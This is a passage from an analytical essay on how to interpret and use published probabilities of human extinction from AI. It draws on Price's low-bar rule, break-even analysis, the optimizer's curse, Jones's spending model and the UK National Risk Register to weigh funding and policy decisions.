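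A second, independent argument greatly reduces the estimated risk. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the risk falls back to about two in a billion.

The formula raises very small estimates and lowers very high ones. Yampolskiy's 99.99% would fall to 92% for someone who saw a 10% chance that his reasoning is flawed and put the risk at 20% in that case. Estimates in the middle of the scale change little if the argument is probably sound, but few people would give an informal argument about future AI a 99.9% chance of being sound. If an argument yields a 10% risk but has an even chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1% if it were wrong, the combined estimate is 5.5%.

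Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is likely to know the chance of a flaw or the risk that remains if there is one. Two of the formula's inputs are therefore guesses, so it cannot defend a probability against Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. But it does weaken the case for dismissing a danger because its calculated risk is tiny, or for giving extinction from AI a probability of exactly zero, as some forecasters did.

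### Price's low bar

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that people can take a grave risk seriously long before they can measure it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) says everyone should learn that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He used this rule to criticize a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of extinction as fearmongering.

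His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its rubber seals had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but NASA officials objected and the engineers' managers overruled them. NASA's management was aiming for a one-in-100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the chance near one in 100.

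For AI, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. But he doesn't say whether the limit applies to each new AI system, each year or the whole century. The difference matters, because airlines make so many flights that their rate still means about three accidents a year. If the limit is yearly, even the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI, 0.38% by 2100 or about 0.005% a year, is roughly 500 times too high for the risk to be ignored.

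An obvious objection is that this rule justifies alarm about anything. Someone could invent a disaster, give it a one-in-a-million chance and demand that governments respond. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger gets someone's wallet by promising an immense reward, though the promise is almost certainly a lie. Price replies that people should consider whether those raising the alarm have relevant expertise, and that in the case of AI, the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny.

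Price's second answer depends on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. They could say that 10% from a worried researcher and one in a million from a crank are both guesses. The appeal to expertise is also weaker for AI than it was for *Challenger*, because the shuttle engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has yet built the kind of system that worries AI researchers most. Price acknowledges this difference and notes that prominent experts take both sides. He still thinks those who would set the risk aside carry the heavier burden of proof, because the consequences would be far worse if they were wrong.

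Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms with criminal courts. Emergency rooms test many healthy people so that they miss as few heart attacks as possible, while courts let some guilty people go so that they convict as few innocent ones as possible. Price's rule suits the decision to investigate a danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor's suits the decision to restrict people's freedom. A government could follow both by investigating AI risk on weak evidence and requiring much stronger evidence before banning anything.

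Price's rule also applies to the remedies. If a ban on AI development had even a small chance of causing a worse disaster, for example by driving the work into secret laboratories, the rule would require officials to consider that chance too.

### The debate after Hubinger's post

Critics of Hubinger's ">10%" made many of these arguments. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that most people assume a percentage from a lead researcher at Anthropic is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting AI extinction. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, and Shendruk made similar complaints about numbers that sound scientific. These objections are a fair warning about how readers interpret Hubinger's job title and his number together, but they don't show that he is wrong.

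The economist and columnist Tim Harford asked what such forecasts are for. He points out that people often make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, advertised his successes heavily, though his method didn't work especially well. Harford worries that the focus on AI takes attention away from nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises.

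He also argues that an accurate forecast can still be useless. Planners at a maker of mainframe computers once forecast world demand for computing power, measured in instructions per second. Even a perfect forecast would not have told them that laptops and game consoles would supply much of that power. Similarly, a correct P(doom) would not show whether the danger comes from engineered viruses, a gradual loss of control or something nobody has imagined, and a government would need to know that to prevent it. Unlike the weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor identify, this one would remain even if the estimate were reliable. Breaking the estimate into causes and steps helps, but only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

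In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers explains that he had avoided the subject partly because he feared where it would lead. If he came to believe that there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he would feel obliged to do something about it. He took up the subject after Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, left mathematical research for AI safety and invited him to advise a new institute. Gowers had once relied mainly on the argument that AI would need wants of its own before it could want to kill people. He now thinks that people who have studied the subject answered his earlier objections long ago.

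He says he is "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position, and hopes only to nudge readers towards taking the question seriously. That aim fits Price's rule. But he also calculates that if mathematicians reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is correct if the probability falls by 0.1 percentage points, such as from 10% to 9.9%. If it falls by 0.1% of its current value, a 10% risk would become 9.99%, and the expected number of lives saved would be about 800,000. Either way, the result depends on how much the mathematicians' work would change the risk, which is at least as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

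### Raising an issue, ranking risks and setting an amount

Much of the disagreement comes from treating every use of a probability alike. An estimate needs only to suggest that the risk may exceed some low threshold to *raise an issue*. Suppose that a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction this century deserves an official inquiry. The tournament's experts put the risk from AI at 300 times that level, its superforecasters at 38 times, and the sceptics in the later collaboration at 12 times. All three groups could have exaggerated tenfold and the case for an inquiry would still hold. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that the answer scale changed the public's estimates by much more than tenfold, and the case might not hold if the scale affects experts as much.

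Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this use. If an estimate only signals that some experts are worried, they write, "so be it", though they doubt that the signal needs a number. Events in September 2026 offer evidence that percentages can draw attention to the danger, but also that experts can warn of it without them. Axios described how the percentages had turned a specialist debate into a question for lawmakers, investors and the public. A week after Hubinger's post, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the danger. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) bases their case on what mathematicians can see for themselves about the speed of development, an argument that needs no probability.

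*Ranking risks* requires the estimates to be in the right order, so an error that inflates them all by the same factor doesn't matter. In the tournament, the experts put extinction from AI at six times the probability of extinction from nuclear war, and the superforecasters at about five times. The two groups' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of eight, but both ranked it first. Other rankings are less stable. The superforecasters and Ord, for example, ranked nuclear war and engineered pathogens differently. Errors may also differ between hazards. Estimates of asteroid risk are based on counted impacts, whereas those for AI may include several of the upward biases that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

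*Setting an amount*, such as how strict a rule should be or how much to spend, requires a roughly correct estimate of the risk. Suppose a restriction on AI is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction by 2100 is above 1%. The experts' median of 3% would justify it, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. The choice of pooling rule could also reverse the decision, because Grilo's mean for the same tournament was above 1% and his geometric mean of odds was below it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for decisions of this kind.

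Even a reliable P(doom) would not be enough for this use, because a government needs to know how much a particular policy would reduce the risk. According to another comment under their essay, this reduction is especially hard to estimate for AI. With asteroids, analysts can compare the danger if nobody does anything with the danger after a rescue mission. AI companies already try to make their products controllable because customers want that, so it is unclear what "doing nothing" would mean. The AI Delphi study came closer to what a government needs by asking for probabilities with and without precautions, though not for extinction.

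## Using a risk probability to divide money and effort

How much to spend on a risk depends on how much of it the next unit of money would remove. If nobody could reduce a 3% risk of extinction from AI, there would be no reason to spend money trying. A far smaller risk would justify spending if a cheap measure could remove most of it. Experts who publish a probability of extinction rarely say what any measure would achieve or cost.

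### What $100 million might buy

Suppose a programme costs $100 million and removes 1% of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, so that a 3% risk falls to 2.97%. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is 8.2 billion × 0.03 × 0.01, or 2.46 million, at about $41 each. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, the same programme saves about 312,000 expected lives at $321 each. If the money removes only 0.01% of the risk, each life costs a hundred times as much:

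| Estimate of the risk | Programme removes 1% of it | Programme removes 0.01% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 3% | $41 per life | $4,100 per life |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | $321 per life | $32,000 per life |

Governments compare such costs with the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates yearly, currently puts it at $14.2 million. At that value, 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. All four costs in the table are far below $14.2 million. Even if the US government counted only its own 340 million people, the worst case would be about $774,000 per life. The decision is therefore the same whether the experts or the superforecasters are right.

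Donors have a much tougher benchmark. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the cost of saving a life at $3,500 to $5,500 for its four recommended programmes, which provide malaria medicine, bed nets, vitamin A and payments for childhood vaccination. If the AI programme removes 1% of the risk, it costs less per life saved than these programmes on either risk estimate. If it removes 0.01%, it costs about the same on the experts' estimate and six to nine times as much on the superforecasters'. The experts' estimate is eight times the superforecasters', while the two guesses about the programme's effect differ by a factor of 100.

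The comparison also treats unlike things as equal. Many people alive today will have died of other causes before 2100, while GiveWell's charities mostly save young children within a year or two. However, the table gives no value to people who would never be born if humanity died out. GiveWell also relies on trials and monitoring, while nobody has measured how much any grant reduces the risk of extinction. Some grants might raise it, for instance by helping companies build more capable systems sooner, and a higher P(doom) would then be a stronger reason not to make them.

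### The probability at which a choice flips

Instead of asking which estimate is right, an analyst can work out how high the risk has to be for a programme to be worthwhile. This is *break-even analysis*:

break-even risk = cost / (people × share of the risk removed × value of saving one life)

For a donor who could otherwise save lives at $4,500 each, the break-even risk is 0.027% if the $100 million removes 1% of the risk, and 2.7% if it removes 0.01%. The experts' median is above both thresholds, and the superforecasters' median is above only the first. For a government that values every life at $14.2 million, the corresponding break-even risks are 1 in 11.6 million and 1 in 116,000.

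The analyst can also hold the risk fixed and solve for the share of it that the AI programme must remove. A donor who accepts the experts' 3% should prefer the programme to the charities if it removes more than 0.009% of the risk, and one who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% should prefer it if it removes more than 0.071%. The disagreement between experts and superforecasters therefore affects the choice only if the share removed lies between those two figures.

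A donor can also use break-even analysis to estimate what better information is worth. Suppose the donor thinks the experts and the superforecasters are equally likely to be right and that the programme removes 0.01% of the risk. The charities would save about 22,200 lives with $100 million. The AI programme would save 24,600 expected lives if the experts are right and 3,100 if the superforecasters are, an average of about 13,900, so the donor should choose the charities. If the donor could learn which group is right before choosing, the average would rise to 23,400. That is a gain of about 1,200 lives over the charities, so at $4,500 per life, learning which group is right is worth at most $5.4 million.

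If the programme removes 1% of the risk, the donor should fund it either way, so the answer is worth nothing. Learning whether the programme works can be worth far more. Suppose the donor accepts the 0.38% estimate but thinks the programme is equally likely to remove 1% of the risk or none of it. Finding out first would save 11,100 more lives on average, worth $50 million, because half the time it would keep the donor from wasting the whole grant.

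Real studies never give such complete answers, and even one of the best questions from the adversarial collaboration would have closed only about 5% of the gap. A donor might learn more by funding research on which safety measures work than by funding another survey of P(doom).

### The optimizer's curse

A funder who picks the programme with the highest estimated value from many will usually be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. Every estimate contains some error, and the highest one is likely to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

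In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by that much on average. With 30 options the shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The shortfall shrinks only slowly when one option really is better than the others. Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in a correction that a simulation error had made their paper understate the curse. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected shortfall is 0.54, not 0.22, and the funder picks the best option 73% of the time.

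The optimizer's curse can also lead a funder to the wrong choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter under Muehlhauser's post imagines ten boxes of gold coins. One holds 50 coins and is labelled accurately. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but large random errors make their labels range from 36 to 60. Someone who takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins instead of 50. *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* compares work on AI safety with cash transfers to poor households. The value of AI safety work is much less certain, so it resembles the badly labelled boxes.

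Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would expect of such a programme before seeing the estimate, and to choose only after that. If the prior and the errors both follow a normal distribution,

corrected value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean), where w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

A noisier estimate has a smaller w, which brings the corrected value closer to the prior. Suppose a funder expects programmes to save 20 lives per $100,000, with a standard deviation of 10. A malaria programme has an estimate of 25 with an error of 5, and an AI programme has an estimate of 60 with an error of 40. For malaria, w is 0.8 and the corrected value is 24. For AI, w is 0.06 and the corrected value is 22.4, so the malaria programme is slightly ahead after the correction.

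But the result depends on the prior. If the funder thinks programmes vary more widely, with a standard deviation of 40, the corrected values are 24.9 for malaria and 40 for AI, so the AI programme ranks higher. Several commenters under Muehlhauser's post made this objection, and one asked where the prior should come from. One option is to infer it from the spread of many similar estimates, as statisticians do in hierarchical models. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a paper that took this approach a year after Smith and Winkler. The approach works for a hundred malaria programmes, but there is no comparable set of AI programmes with known results.

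Some funders use a cruder rule that needs no exact prior. *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026) describes "cluster thinking", which limits how much any one uncertain argument can affect the decision. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another counts for no more than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. The limit protects funders from wild errors, but it would also make them undervalue a cause that really was 100,000 times better. Neither the limit nor a prior removes an error that all the estimates share.

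### Jones's spending model

The economist Charles Jones built a model that turns a probability of extinction into a budget. In Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, a country spends a share of its GDP every year for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. Spending lowers the risk along a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−kx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, x is the share of GDP spent, and k is how quickly the removable risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Jones values a life at $10 million, about 180 times an average American's yearly consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

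Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. That figure falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if it is 2%. It is 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% if the country also cares about one future generation the size of the present one. Jones then ran ten million simulations with the inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that he can't name the right number, but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Jones suggests at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

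Jones's baseline result, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, conflicts with his own figure for what safety is worth. He calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP, but this spending would cost 158% of a year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The conflict probably arises because the model compares the benefit with one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts for ten.

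A cost-per-life calculation supports this explanation. In the baseline, spending $310 billion in one year cuts the probability of extinction by about 0.0035 percentage points. Among 340 million Americans, this saves about 11,700 expected lives at $26 million each, well above the $10 million Jones assigns to a life. If the government counted all 8.2 billion people, the cost would fall to about $1.1 million per life and the spending would be worthwhile. The choice of whose lives to count can therefore affect the answer more than the choice between most published estimates of the risk.

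Counting all ten years of cost means the risk must be ten times as high to justify the same spending. The table applies both versions to several risks, with Jones's other baseline values unchanged. It treats the tournament's medians for 2100 as if all the danger fell within the next decade, which favours spending.

| Risk over the decade | Yearly share of GDP, Jones's formula | Yearly share, counting ten years of cost |
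|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 5.3% | 0% |
| 1% (Jones's baseline) | 15.8% | 0% |
| 3% (experts) | 27.4% | 2.7% |
| 10% (Hubinger's lower bound) | 39.5% | 15.8% |

Jones's formula gives enormous budgets for both the experts' and the superforecasters' risk estimates, so their disagreement affects only how much the country should spend, whereas under the corrected formula it affects whether the country should spend anything. Spending breaks even at a risk of 0.24% under Jones's formula and 2.4% under the corrected one. Both figures assume Jones's guess about how effective the spending would be. If the first few billion dollars bought unusually good safety research, some spending would be worthwhile at much lower risks, even if spending 1% of GDP were not.

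### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Growiec and Prettner, whose invented components of P(doom) came up earlier, ask a different question. They imagine a planner who acts in everyone's interest and must decide whether to build AI that would greatly speed up economic growth but might kill everyone at once. If W₀ is the total value of a future without such AI and W₁ the value of one in which it arrives and proves safe, the planner should build it only if (1 − p)W₁ is greater than W₀. The highest tolerable risk is therefore

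p = 1 − W₀ / W₁

The answer depends mostly on *risk aversion*, a number for how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. These are the results of Growiec and Prettner for growth of 30% a year with AI and 1.75% without it, when the planner discounts the future by 3% a year:

| Risk aversion | Highest tolerable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
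| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(One sentence of the paper gives the third figure as 0.0028%, but its table and later discussion have 0.28%.)

The sudden drop occurs because the value of consumption has a ceiling when risk aversion is above 1. At 1 or below, value keeps rising without limit as wealth grows, so an immense fortune can make up for a large chance of death. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, in line with most empirical estimates, and conclude that the planner should refuse nearly any AI that isn't almost completely safe. Under either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%, the planner refuses the AI at 1.5 and builds it at 1.

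The 0.28% also depends on how close people are assumed to be to that ceiling already. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps someone alive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, people already have 99.5% of all the value that consumption could give them, so faster growth can add almost nothing. If people consumed 100 times the minimum, they would have 90% of that value, and the same formula would put the highest tolerable risk at about 6%. The experts' 3% is below that limit, so building the AI would be justified. Growiec and Prettner vary risk aversion, growth and discounting widely, but not this starting point.

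They also estimate how much people would give up to remove the risk altogether. With risk aversion at 1, the planner would pay 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The planner would still pay at least 10% to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance after 50 years. They contrast this with an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and call the underinvestment "colossal".

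That comparison is a persuasive reason to consider spending more, but it can't set a budget. Growiec and Prettner's figure is the price of a complete guarantee of safety, which nobody offers. Jones's model has problems, but it does include a term for how much the spending reduces the risk.

### What funders and governments do

Large donors use cost-per-life estimates to allocate money where they can check the results. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $175 million for 2026 to GiveWell's recommendations. Its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that more than $1 billion in earlier commitments has saved over 100,000 lives, by GiveWell's estimates. That is roughly $10,000 per life, about twice the cost for the leading charities, perhaps because some of the money went to programmes that mainly raise incomes. Using $10,000 as the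 benchmark would lower the break-even risk for the weaker AI programme from 2.7% to 1.2%.

Gowers applied the same arithmetic to mathematicians' work on AI safety, and also reported Tsimerman's view that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more. A treaty costs little public money, so cost per life is a poor way to compare it with a research grant. Its main drawbacks are the political effort it requires and the delay to AI's benefits.

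Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis, applied to catastrophes, already implies much more spending on prevention. They reject arguments that rest on the value of all future generations, because such arguments would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which a democratic government could not impose.

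National planners often put risks into broad bands. The UK's register of serious emergencies, which the government updated in July 2026, covers 95 risks. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials and outside experts rate each one from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. They cover the next two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks and the next five years for everything else. A future pandemic, for example, has a likelihood of 5–25% and the highest impact rating.

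The bands are too wide to show much of the dispute about extinction. If the risk is constant over time, the tournament experts' 3% by 2100 becomes about 0.195% over five years and the superforecasters' figure becomes 0.024%, so both fall in the lowest band. Hubinger's 10% over a decade would be about 5.1% over five years, in the second-highest band. The impact scale doesn't separate extinction from lesser disasters either, since a failure of the water supply also has the highest rating.

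Extinction would not appear in the register anyway, because officials plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario" that leaves out highly unlikely extremes. That is sensible for deciding how many generators a hospital needs, but the study of extinction risk is entirely about those extremes.

The register also largely leaves out AI, though it considers how AI could worsen emergencies such as cyber attacks. A member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem rather than a sudden emergency (*Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis, 2026). A sudden loss of control fits that category badly. The government covers 26 chronic risks in its separate *Chronic risks analysis*.

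### Spreading money and choosing robustly

A funder who can't settle the probabilities can still divide money sensibly. The first grants in a field usually achieve more than later ones, so it rarely makes sense to put a large budget into a single cause. Suppose each $50 million spent on AI halves the remaining risk from AI, and each $50 million spent on nuclear war halves the remaining risk from nuclear war. With $300 million and the tournament experts' figures for extinction, 3% for AI and 0.5% for nuclear war, the best division is about $215 million for AI and $85 million for nuclear war. The superforecasters' figures are much lower, 0.38% and 0.07%, but give nearly the same division, about $211 million and $89 million.

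Switching from one group's estimates to the other's barely changes the split, because both groups consider AI five or six times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Their eightfold disagreement about AI matters when a donor compares spending on AI risk with spending on malaria, whose results don't depend on anyone's P(doom). The example assumes money works equally well against both dangers. Evidence that it doesn't could change the split far more than switching estimates does.

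A cautious funder can also choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the alternative. In the earlier example where $100 million removes 0.01% of the AI risk, choosing the charities would save about 2,400 fewer lives than choosing the AI programme if the experts are right. Choosing the AI programme would save about 19,100 fewer lives than choosing the charities if the superforecasters are right. The charities are therefore the safer choice, and the funder doesn't need to decide how far to trust each group. If the programme removes 1% of the risk, it is the better choice on both estimates.

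Some measures also help against many dangers, so their value doesn't depend on any single probability. The British government keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams to deal with consequences that many emergencies share, such as interrupted services and large numbers of sick people. Better detection of new diseases would help whether a pandemic came from nature, a laboratory accident or someone using AI to design a virus. Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience on the same grounds.

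General preparedness works best against disasters that leave functioning institutions behind. Stockpiles and response teams would do little against an AI system that had permanently taken control, and the estimates of 10% and 0.38% matter most for that danger. Protecting against it requires specific work, such as alignment research or limits on dangerous systems, so a funder still has to judge how much of the risk that work could remove.
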